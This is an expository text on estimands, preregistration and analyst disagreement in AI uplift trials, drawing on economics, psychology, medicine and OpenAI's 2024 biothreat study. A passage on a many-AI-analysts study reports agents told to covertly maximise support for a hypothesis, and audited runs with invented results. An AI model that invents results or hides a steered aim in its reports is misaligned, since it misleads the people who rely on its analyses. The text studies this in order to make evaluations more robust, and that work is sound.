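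Registration makes a change of target visible, because the registry keeps the original, dated plan and anyone can compare it with the published report. The team can still change the target, and sometimes should. This protection works only if the plan is precise enough for a report to contradict it and somebody checks.

### What a free choice costs

Suppose a team tests k effects that are all truly zero, and treats any P-value below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95^k, so

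chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

Even if an AI system has no effect, a team that runs independent tests for five effects at the 5% significance level has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result to report. The chance rises to 40% for ten effects and 92% for fifty.

Outcomes in a real trial are rarely independent, because the same people produce all of them. Someone who writes an accurate plan will often write a complete one too. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive among five tests falls to about 18%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 10%, and at perfect correlation it is 5%, since the five tests are then equivalent to one. Higher correlation concentrates false positives in fewer studies, but the average number stays at 0.25 per study.

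A developer hoping to show that a model is safe has the opposite temptation. Suppose AI access improves all five outcomes, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement. If the tests are independent, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that the trial misses at least one improvement, which the developer could then put at the top of its report as a reassuring result.

Choosing between the effect of access and the effect of use hardly changes the false positive rate, because if the first (the intention-to-treat effect) is zero, the second (the complier effect) is too. But it can change the size of the result. In the invented trial with a twofold threshold, access multiplied the success rate by 1.5 and use multiplied it by 2. If a safety rule depends on such a threshold, a team can choose its verdict by choosing which effect to report, even without a false positive, and no correction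 for multiple tests will prevent this.

### Registered targets can still differ

*Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) describes a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The investigators estimated two effects on glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The estimated difference was −0.18 percentage points if all patients had kept to their treatment and taken nothing extra, and −0.09 regardless of what patients actually took. The first estimate was twice the second, though neither was statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.08 and P = 0.35).

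Suppose two teams had run the analysis separately, and one had registered the first effect and the other the second. Both could have followed their plans exactly and still published different answers. Registration prevents this kind of disagreement only if the teams register the same target, which they would have to agree on beforehand.

A plan also can't prevent a self-serving choice that a team makes before it has any data. A developer that expects few participants to use its model can register the intention-to-treat effect, knowing that non-use will shrink it. The result could then mislead anyone worried about a determined user, even though the registration was genuine.

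### The record in economics, psychology and medicine

Direct evidence on registration in AI evaluation is scarce, so most of what we know comes from fields that adopted it earlier. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes significant. P-hacking produces too many results just above the threshold for significance and too few just below.

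Registration alone made no visible difference. Registered and unregistered trials had about the same share of results just over the threshold for statistical significance. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were 1.65 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times if it wasn't.

Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found a different result when they divided the registered trials by whether the team had attached an analysis plan. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that was statistically significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan. Journals were 1.38 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one from trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely from registered trials without one. In the published version, the researchers concluded that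 registrations often contain too little detail to constrain what researchers do later.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that plans work, because researchers who write plans may be more careful to begin with. The definitions were also generous. A trial counted as registered if the team filed before its end date, when some data could already have arrived, and any attached write-up counted as a plan. Only 29 of the articles described trials registered before they started. The American Economic Association's journals had required registration of field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test statistics in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. This suggests that requiring registration may not be enough to get AI trials registered in time.

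Results from psychology are less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 registered studies with 193 related unregistered ones. The registered studies reported just as many positive results, and their effects were no smaller. They did have larger samples, and more of them included a power calculation. Planning early seems to have improved the studies' design, even if it didn't restrain the analysis.

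One likely reason is that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Of the 27 studies whose plans were accessible and detailed enough to compare with the article, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 (89%) departed from the plan at least once without fully disclosing it.

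| Part of the plan | Undisclosed departures, of 27 studies | Fully disclosed departures |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis | 13 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 12 | 5 |
| Sample size | 5 | 6 |

Some of these departures were trivial, such as when one team recruited 81 children instead of 80 and said so. Changes to exclusion criteria matter more for an estimand, because a team that drops participants for a reason it hadn't registered may estimate an effect in a different population. The figures may also be too low, because Claesen and colleagues recorded no departure where a plan was vague but compatible with the article.

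These were early studies from a single journal, but larger reviews found similar problems. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues) examined 300 psychology studies and found frequent undisclosed departures from the registered plans, with no sign of improvement over time. More detailed registration templates did tend to produce more usable plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 registrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies had left out at least one registered hypothesis.

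Medicine has been registering studies for longer than any other field, but its plans have usually omitted the estimand. Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 trials published in six leading medical journals in 2020. None of the articles stated every attribute of the estimand. Pairs of statisticians then tried to work out the estimand from the methods, and succeeded for 117 trials (46%). For 117 of the other 138, they couldn't tell how the team had handled intercurrent events.

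The plans were hardly clearer than the articles. A protocol or analysis plan was available for 231 of the trials, but only four of these defined the estimand in full, and ten more defined part of it. Even then, eight trials had intercurrent events that their plans didn't cover. Many of the trials predate ICH's 2019 addendum, so practice may have improved since. Still, a reader could have confirmed that these teams followed their plans without learning what effect they had estimated.

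Cro and colleagues also found that 112 trials reported a second analysis that handled intercurrent events differently, and that 63 of them wrongly presented it as a check on the same question. A team that registers two estimands under one name can still choose between them later.

### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

The best-known argument about multiple comparisons in AI evaluation began when OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, then randomly gave half of each cohort GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which came from the GPT-4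 group. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

| Cohort | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Gain in completeness (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version that answers dangerous questions | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard version with safeguards | 0.25 | 0.41 |

OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests on all five outcomes for each of five tasks in two cohorts, making 50 comparisons. It used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests, in this case lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001. None of the differences was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction.

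The dispute centred on the footnote. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected in his Substack newsletter that a Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated tests with no clear hypothesis. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate, and that the correction had therefore hidden a result that should worry readers. He called this the reverse of p-hacking and thought it was probably an accident.

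He was right that the correction makes real differences harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. For the same chance at 0.001, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations. Bonferroni's method is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness surely were.

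Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that among the experts, the GPT-4 group had more high scorers on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If the stronger researchers happened to land in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have led on every task. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that experts might be four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4. A one-sided exact test gives P = 0.17. He had also picked that task after seeing the results for all of them, which registration is supposed to prevent. He did, however, present the figure as a reason for a follow-up, and asked for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered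 test.

OpenAI had already conceded part of the argument in its report, warning that standard statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas for a safety tripwire a false negative could be far worse. By March, Walsh was describing the critics' core objection as being about whether the correction was appropriate.

OpenAI's report doesn't mention a registered plan. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its primary outcome, it would have had no reason to correct that result for the other outcomes, and the result in the footnote would have been the main finding. If it had registered all 50 tests with a Bonferroni correction, the published conclusion would have been the same, and Marcus could have criticised the plan but not the analysis. Either way, readers would have known which result OpenAI had meant to rely on. A plan would also have shown whether OpenAI chose 8 out of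 10 as its threshold for concern before it saw the scores.

An adequate plan would have had to specify whose accuracy to test. OpenAI's footnote refers to "this difference", which could mean the difference for the experts, the students or both together. Testing the two cohorts separately requires at least two tests. Pooling them averages the effects of two different treatments, because the experts had a model that answered dangerous questions and the students had one that sometimes refused. Marcus's "single most obvious test" therefore still needs a defined estimand.

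Registration would not have resolved the larger disagreement, which was about whether a gain of 0.88 points should worry anyone. Nobody disputed the estimate itself, and a correction for multiple tests doesn't change it. OpenAI admitted that it didn't know what increase would be dangerous. The scoring rule was also open to question. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. This makes sense if a missed step would ruin a real attempt, but it hides what else the participant had learned. Even if OpenAI had registered the rule in advance, critics could still have called it a poor measure of danger.

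### Models that change, tasks that can't be published

A team that registers its target assumes it knows what it will test. But developers often replace models within months, and the version named in a plan may disappear before the last participant finishes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version, but outside researchers who test a commercial model may not be able to. They can still register what they will do if the model changes, which SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for the protocols of clinical trials that involve AI, already recommends. Without a rule set before the update, a team could see how people perform with the new version and then decide whether to count those results.

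However, a trial that follows its registration perfectly may still report the effect of a model that nobody uses any more. Developers also test models under intense time pressure, so they have little time to draft a long plan. A developer that runs the same trial on each new model could save time by registering the full design once and filing only the model's name and the start date for each trial. This would also stop the developer from adjusting the estimand between releases.

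Studies of dangerous tasks are harder to register publicly, because a public plan for a biological weapons study could itself be harmful. OpenAI withheld its tasks and most of its scoring rubric for this reason. It also limited its sample, partly because every participant learns something about biological threats and repeated studies would expose more people. Such studies have the greatest need for a precise public record, but publishing one is also riskiest for them, and their samples tend to be small.

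A developer has no general duty to publish an uplift study, so it could run several, follow each one's plan exactly, and report only the one it liked. Only a register that lists every study, including the unpublished ones, would let outsiders notice the missing ones, and developers have little reason to join one voluntarily. Walsh pointed out that a perceived conflict of interest lingers if companies fund their own studies, but that independent researchers may not have access to unreleased or modified models such as the one OpenAI gave its experts.

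### Sealed plans and the STREAM standard

A sealed registration could protect sensitive details and still fix the target. The simplest method is to publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters computed from the document. Changing a single word in the plan produces a different string, so an auditor who is later shown the plan can confirm that nobody has altered it. However, the auditor can't tell from the hash how many other plans exist, so a team could seal ten plans with ten different primary outcomes and open only the one that matched its results.

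Giving the plan to an independent body closes that loophole if the body records every plan it receives. The body could also read the plan before the trial starts and tell the team if the plan omits the comparator or how dropouts will be handled. But the public has to trust that the body is competent and independent.

Most of an estimand doesn't need to be sealed. OpenAI could have published its population, model versions, comparator, primary outcome, treatment of non-use and threshold for concern without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Only the tasks and the detailed rubric were dangerous to publish. A public plan with those in a sealed appendix would have answered most of the questions that Marcus raised. The psychology and economics studies described above examined ordinary registrations, so they don't show how well a sealed one would work.

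The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to this arrangement. It recommends that developers give details too sensitive to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. But if the third party first sees the rubric when the developer reports its results, it can't confirm that the rubric came before the scores. If the developer handed over the same material before the trial, the statement would be evidence that the target was registered in advance.

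Several of STREAM's criteria are relevant to the choice of target. One is whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Another is whether it gives the conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered them in advance. OpenAI's 2024 study would have had difficulty meeting the first criterion, since OpenAI had not worked out what size of gain would be meaningful. A developer who met this criterion before testing would have to settle much of what OpenAI and its critics argued about afterwards.

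However, STREAM assesses reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer can apparently satisfy the falsification criterion by stating the conditions and admitting that it registered nothing. This disclosure would help readers judge how much weight to give the conclusions, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing a target late.

The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks. Its advice on uplift studies is preliminary and appears in an appendix, outside the criteria that reviewers score. A developer can therefore earn full marks for its benchmarks without defining the estimand of an uplift trial in the same report.

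## Do teams analysing the same data agree once the estimand is fixed?

In a many-analyst study, several teams independently test the same hypothesis on the same dataset, and the organisers compare their answers. Because the teams all have the same data, chance differences between samples can't explain why their answers differ. The teams must have estimated different things, estimated the same thing in different ways, or made mistakes.

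In the best-known study of this kind, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams a question about immigration policy, and the teams' estimates also varied substantially. In both studies, analysts' prior beliefs about the hypothesis were not strongly associated with their results, so wishful thinking is not an obvious explanation for the variation.

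### What the football teams were estimating

The football data covered 2,034 players and 3,147 referees, and recorded how many red cards each player received from each referee. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.9 to 2.9, with a median of 1.31. Players receive a red card in about 0.4% of games, so an odds ratio of 1.31 means roughly one extra red card per 800 games.

In 2021, two sociologists reanalysed the data and argued that the organisers had asked an unclear question. They identified at least four interpretations of it in the teams' reports. Some teams compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players received red cards. Most asked whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently because of their skin tone. Others looked for the set of variables that best predicted red cards and checked whether it included skin tone. A few tried unorthodox methods, hoping to find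 something new.

The simple comparison and the discrimination question can have different answers even with perfect data. Suppose that defenders receive 6 red cards per 1,000 games and attackers receive 2, whatever their skin tone. If three quarters of dark-skinned players are defenders, but only one quarter of light-skinned players are, then dark-skinned players receive 5 red cards per 1,000 games and light-skinned players receive 3. The simple comparison gives a difference of 2 per 1,000, while comparing players in the same position gives no difference.

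To see how much a clear question would help, the sociologists chose the discrimination question and ran 486 regressions, each with a different combination of control variables such as age, height, weight, position and club. All 486 odds ratios were above 1, and 68% were statistically significant. The median was 1.28, close to the original teams' median, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams.

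That comparison exaggerates how much a clear question helps. Two of the original teams reported odds ratios of about 2.9, and without them the standard deviation would have been roughly 0.2. Besides the estimand, the sociologists fixed the type of model, the prepared data and the list of allowed controls. As they acknowledged, their simulation therefore left out coding errors and differences in data preparation.

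A fairer test uses the ten original teams that clearly set out to measure discrimination. They prepared the data and chose their methods themselves, and their odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. This suggests that a shared target removes much of the disagreement. However, nobody assigned teams to the discrimination question at random, and teams that state their question clearly may also be more careful analysts.

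Agreement also doesn't show that the answer is right, because all 486 regressions would share an error caused by a factor missing from the data. For example, the data didn't record how many minutes each player spent on the pitch, and players who play for longer have more chances to be sent off. The sociologists calculated that an unmeasured factor with a correlation of only 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would make their result non-significant. They thought it fairly likely that such factors existed.

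### Fixing the design, then the data

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner et al., 2025) came closer to an experiment on pre-specification. In the study, 146 teams estimated the same effect three times, with less freedom each time. They estimated how eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected people's chances of working full-time. DACA is a US programme, introduced in 2012, that gave temporary permission to work to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

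In the open round, teams could choose how to prepare and analyse the survey data. In the shared-design round, the organisers defined a treated group and an untreated comparison group, and told teams to compare how employment changed in each. For example, if full-time work rose from 50% to 58% in the treated group and from 60% to 63% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. In the clean-data round, teams used the same design on a dataset the organisers had prepared.

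| | Open | Shared design | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of the estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Width of the middle half | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Statistically significant estimates | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Width of the middle half of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

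Sharing a design slightly widened the range containing the middle half of the estimates, and sharing clean data then narrowed it to about three quarters of its original width. The paper's headline widths of 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 percentage points weight precise estimates more heavily but follow the same pattern. The standard deviation did not fall, because a few teams reported extreme effects in every round. In the clean-data round, the estimates still ranged from −81 to +65 percentage points. Huntington-Klein and Portner had registered tests for a change in the variance of the estimates, and none was significant.

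The study is less informative about fixing the estimand than about fixing the analysis, because the teams had most of the estimand from the start. The instructions for the open round specified the population (Mexican-born people of Hispanic-Mexican ethnicity living in the United States), the treatment (eligibility for DACA), the outcome (usually working at least 35 hours a week) and the years (2013 to 2016). Nobody can observe how much eligible people would have worked without DACA, so each team had to choose a comparison group. This choice is part of the analysis, and it varied widely between teams. Some used nearly the entire survey, including people quite unlike those who were eligible.

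The organisers also changed the estimand between rounds. For the shared-design round, they narrowed the age range of the treated group and added an education or military service requirement that they had mistakenly left out of the open round. The later estimates therefore apply to a somewhat different group, so the rise in the median from 3 to 5 points may partly reflect a larger effect in that group.

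### Why the shared design didn't help

Most teams did not follow the shared design exactly. Between a fifth and a third matched the organisers' definition of the treated group in full, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. DACA required people to have arrived before their sixteenth birthday, but some teams included people who arrived at 16. Others left out the citizenship rule. Four teams counted non-veterans as eligible where the definition called for veterans, probably because they misread a code in the survey data.

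These departures explain much of the extra spread. The estimates in the shared-design round formed two clusters, one near the typical result of the open round and the other near what most teams later found with clean data. Teams that followed the definition exactly were more likely to be in the second cluster. The written instructions narrowed the permitted choices, but teams still had to turn those instructions into code.

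The choice of control variables had no major impact on the estimates, even though the teams used 333 different sets across 435 submissions. Peer review did not bring the estimates closer together, and the researchers' experience did not predict what they found. A team's estimate in the open round was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with its estimate in the clean-data round, so the differences seem to come from particular decisions rather than from some teams consistently favouring large effects.

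Even when teams used the same data and design, the middle half of their estimates spanned 2.7 points, and about a third of the teams found no significant effect. Some of the disagreement may come from reporting errors, because the organisers took the estimates from a survey and did not check them against the teams' code. Practice or fatigue could also have contributed to the changes between rounds, because no group of teams repeated the task without new restrictions.

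### AI agents with the estimand supplied

Recruiting 146 teams is slow and expensive. Bertran and colleagues replaced the human analysts with AI agents, which can repeat an analysis thousands of times. The agents ran on two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand, and had up to an hour to write and run code. It chose its own methods and had to report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval and whether the hypothesis was supported.

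| Dataset | Hypothesis | Estimand supplied | Examples of what agents decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football referees | Dark-skinned players are more likely to get red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card | Type of regression, treatment of rare events |
| METR's developer trial | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of geometric mean times with and without AI, comparing tasks within each developer | Controls, tasks recorded as taking no time |
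| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely | Standardised regression coefficient for TV news as a predictor of mismatch | Controls, which election years to combine |

Bertran and colleagues supplied the estimands so that agents would not disagree merely because some calculated an odds ratio and others calculated a risk difference. For METR's trial, which found a slowdown, they specified geometric means, which resolved an inconsistency between the trial's original formula and its regression.

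A Claude model then audited the transcript of every run and passed 3,303 of 4,946 (67%). The reasons for failure included invented results, missing measures of uncertainty and analyses that estimated something other than the stated estimand. Agents therefore didn't always estimate the estimand they were given, just as the economists didn't always follow a written design.

Even among the runs that passed, estimates of the effect on the election surveys ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues found similar patterns in the other two datasets, and traced the differences to choices such as the number of controls, the type of regression and the method for calculating standard errors.

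Analysts who all estimate a geometric mean from the METR data could still get different results, depending on how they handle any task with a recorded time of zero. The geometric mean depends on logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. Suppose one task took 0 minutes and another took 60. Dropping the zero gives an average of 60 minutes. Adding one minute to each time before averaging, then subtracting it again, gives 6.8 minutes. Adding and subtracting a tenth of a minute instead gives 2.4 minutes.

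The remaining disagreement can't all be attributed to methods, because the estimands were not completely fixed. The football estimand is an "adjusted" difference, but the summary definition doesn't list the variables to adjust for. An agent that controls for a player's position and one that doesn't may be answering different questions, as in the example of defenders and attackers. In the election surveys, combining different years changes the population. METR's trial has less of this problem because the random assignment of tasks makes the comparison fair without controls, though an analyst may still add them to make the estimate more precise.

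Every agent received an estimand, so the study measures the disagreement that remains when analysts have one, but not how much disagreement the estimand removed. To measure that, Bertran and colleagues would have needed to give some agents only the hypothesis and compare the spread of their results with the spread among the other agents.

### Neutral and leading prompts

Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to search extensively for the most favourable analysis it could defend. The fifth told it to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and not to disclose this aim in its report.

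Runs under the most aggressive prompt supported the hypothesis more often than runs under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 percentage points on METR's trial. These gaps measure how far someone can steer an agent, but not how much agents disagree when nobody is steering them.

The evidence is less precise on how much agents disagree without steering. The paper gives no figure for the spread of estimates under the neutral prompt alone, and its charts appear to combine all five prompts, so the full range probably overstates what neutral agents would produce. Leading prompts can't be the only cause of disagreement, though, because different models given the same prompt often reached different verdicts on the football and METR data, and P-values on the election surveys varied widely under every prompt. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was likely or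 unlikely had a modest effect compared with telling it to search for support.

A gap in verdicts can also exaggerate a gap in estimates, because a small change in an estimate or its standard error can turn "not supported" into "supported" when the effect is close to the significance threshold. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps differed between datasets because the underlying effects differed in strength.

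The audit reduced the steering but did not eliminate it. It rejected 53% of runs under the prompt that asked for a favourable analysis and 57% under the most aggressive prompt, compared with 21% to 23% under the other three. Restricting the comparison to approved runs changes the estimand, as a per-protocol analysis does, because the difference between two prompts then partly reflects which analyses passed the audit.

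In under 1% of analyses, an agent reported support for a hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a simple program. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs, the lowest rate of the four, and 48% of the runs from the model with the highest rate. Its own runs may have been better, or it may have judged them more leniently. It is also unclear how closely the agents' choices resemble those of human analysts, who may know more about the subject and make different mistakes.

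### Giving the agents a full specification

In a further test, Bertran and colleagues fixed much more of the analysis by giving the agents the written specification of one of the 29 human teams in the football study. The agents could depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around that team's original result. The agents still had to settle details the team had not written down, but their choices did not change the conclusion.

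This result is encouraging for anyone who writes a detailed analysis plan, but it comes from one specification applied to one dataset. The football study is also famous, and in pilot runs some agents recalled its published findings instead of analysing the data. An agent that knows roughly what answer to expect might reproduce it more easily than one working on an unpublished trial.

Bertran and colleagues propose using the same method to improve plans. If many agents follow a plan and get similar results, the details it leaves out probably don't matter much. If the results differ, the agents' choices show which details the plan needs to specify, such as the rule for outliers or the method for standard errors. An evaluator could run this check on simulated data before an uplift trial begins, when changing the plan can't favour either result.

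### How closely reanalyses match published results

The football and election datasets may be unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, used a broader sample of one claim from each of 100 published studies. They recruited at least five researchers to reanalyse the data for each claim, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

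| Comparison with the original study | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 2% |

On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, like many IQ tests, the narrower tolerance is less than one point and the wider one is three. Many of the mismatches could therefore be unimportant in practice. But more than four in ten reanalyses fell outside even the wider tolerance, and all the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

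The reanalysts had a partly fixed target. They could run any analyses to judge the conclusion. For the effect size, Aczel and colleagues asked for a single result. If several results in a paper matched the claim, they also specified details such as the exclusions or the measure. They did not specify the statistical model. The reanalysts could also read the original article, which may have led some of them to use similar methods.

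All reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims, but for less than a third of the observational ones. Aczel and colleagues suggest this is because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. This comparison is the most relevant one for uplift studies, since most are randomised trials, but it also shows that randomisation doesn't guarantee that analysts will all agree.

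Effects averaged 0.73 standard deviations in the original studies, against 0.49 in the reanalyses. Part of this gap is expected, because Aczel and colleagues selected claims that the original researchers had backed with a significant result. They hypothesise that pre-registration would reduce or remove this kind of bias towards larger effects, but would have little impact on disagreement between analysts, since two teams can register different reasonable analyses. Their study did not test either hypothesis.

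### Fixing the estimand and fixing the analysis

The invented trial with a twofold threshold shows how the two kinds of agreement differ. In that trial, 30 of 100 people with AI access and 20 of 100 controls completed the task. Suppose that results are missing for 5 people in the AI group and 15 in the control group because of illness and other unrelated problems, and that the totals count these 20 people as non-completers.

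| Team | Estimand | Treatment of lost results | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Effect of access | Counts them as failures | 10 points |
| B | Effect of access | Leaves them out | 8 points |
| C | Effect of use among compliers | Counts them as failures | 20 points |

Team C's figure is the complier effect calculated earlier. If the teams agree to estimate the effect of access, team C's figure falls to 10 and only the difference between 8 and 10 remains. If they also agree on how to treat lost results, they will all report the same number.

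That number could still be wrong. If all 15 of the missing controls would have succeeded and none of the 5 missing AI users would have, access lowered the success rate by 5 points. In the opposite case, it raised the rate by 15. When teams all follow the same rule, their results hide this uncertainty unless they also report what happens under other assumptions. Analysts who fix the estimand can judge one another's methods against the same target. If they also fix the analysis, their answers will match even if the shared method is a poor one.

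A written plan may not be enough to fix an analysis, as the economists' shared-design round showed. The surest way is to write the code in advance and test it on simulated data, but code can also fail if researchers don't maintain and document it. LMU Munich describes an audit in which researchers tried to reproduce 699 published results from 100 randomly chosen social science articles. They could reproduce only about half of the numbers. Incomplete or poorly documented materials blocked 23% of the attempts. Where the numbers differed, many of the differences were small.

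Evaluators who want to show the remaining uncertainty can register one main analysis and have other analysts, human or AI, try alternatives for the same estimand. They should not treat the extra analyses as extra evidence about the effect. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, explain that standard methods for combining studies assume that each estimate comes from new data. When K teams analyse one dataset, and each estimate has the same standard error, the standard error of their average should be

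√(se² + τ² ÷ K)

where se is the standard error of a single estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the differences caused by the analysts' choices. Suppose se is 0.15 and τ is 0.10. With 100 analysts, the correct standard error is about 0.150, almost the same as for one analysis. The standard method would give √((se² + τ²) ÷ K), or 0.018, and make the result look more than eight times as precise as it is. A developer could make that mistake very cheaply with AI agents, by running a hundred analyses of one small uplift trial and reporting their average with a tiny margin of error.

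## Do separate studies agree once their estimands match?

Evaluation teams, unlike the teams in a many-analyst study, usually recruit their own participants or run their own attacks, so their results also differ by chance. If AI access doubled novices' odds of success, a trial like Active Site's would have about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Two exact copies of that trial would therefore disagree on whether the effect was significant 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). Matching estimands can't remove this disagreement, and any test of whether matching helps has to allow for it.

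### Copying drug trials with insurance records

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using three US databases of insurance claims, which record diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs. For each trial, they listed the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and time frame, and looked for the nearest equivalents in the records. They then compared people who had started one drug with people who had started another, after matching the two groups on more than 100 characteristics.

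Most results were hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an outcome, such as heart attacks, on one treatment by the rate on the other. Wang and Schneeweiss compared each database result with the corresponding trial's result. They also split the 32 pairs into 16 in which the database study closely matched the trial's design and 16 in which it didn't.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | Closer copies | Looser copies |
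|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Gap small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The closer copies agreed with their trials about as well as a second trial would have. If two unbiased studies have the same target and the same precision, one study's estimate falls inside the other's 95% interval 83% of the time, because both estimates vary. That figure approaches 95% if the second study is much larger. The closer copies' 88%, in the third row, is within this range, and the looser copies' 50% is far below it.

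One mismatch came from trials that compared drugs for patients in hospital with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Insurance claims don't record drugs given in hospital, so the database studies started counting when patients collected their first prescription after discharge. This excluded everyone who died in hospital and missed the early days, when the drugs' effects probably began to differ. The hazard ratio was 0.81 in one of these trials, TRITON-TIMI 38, and 0.88 in the corresponding database study. The change in population and time frame would be expected to weaken the effect, although a gap this small could also be due to chance.

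The largest disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The trial's hazard ratio was 0.85 and the database study's was 1.13, both statistically significant. IMPACT required patients to stop their usual maintenance drugs when they entered the trial, which can make symptoms flare up. If one of the trial's treatments replaces what a patient was taking and the other doesn't, the second group will do worse for a reason that doesn't apply to people starting treatment in ordinary practice. So the two studies probably had different estimands, even though they compared the same drugs for the same disease.

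### Why the comparison is only suggestive

Registration can't explain why the closer copies did better, because Wang and Schneeweiss registered all 32 protocols before comparing outcomes between drugs. But they divided the copies into closer and looser groups after the fact, and how easy a trial was to copy wasn't randomly assigned. All five asthma and COPD trials were in the looser group, for example, so something about lung disease or its treatment could explain part of the gap.

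The division also mixes differences in estimand with bias. Three trials counted as loosely copied because their database studies had no placebo group and used a much cheaper drug instead. Wang and Schneeweiss expected patients on the cheaper drug to be poorer, in ways that insurance records capture badly. In one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the drug had no effect on the outcome (a hazard ratio of 1.00), but the database study suggested a substantial benefit (0.81). Defining the estimand more clearly would not have corrected that error.

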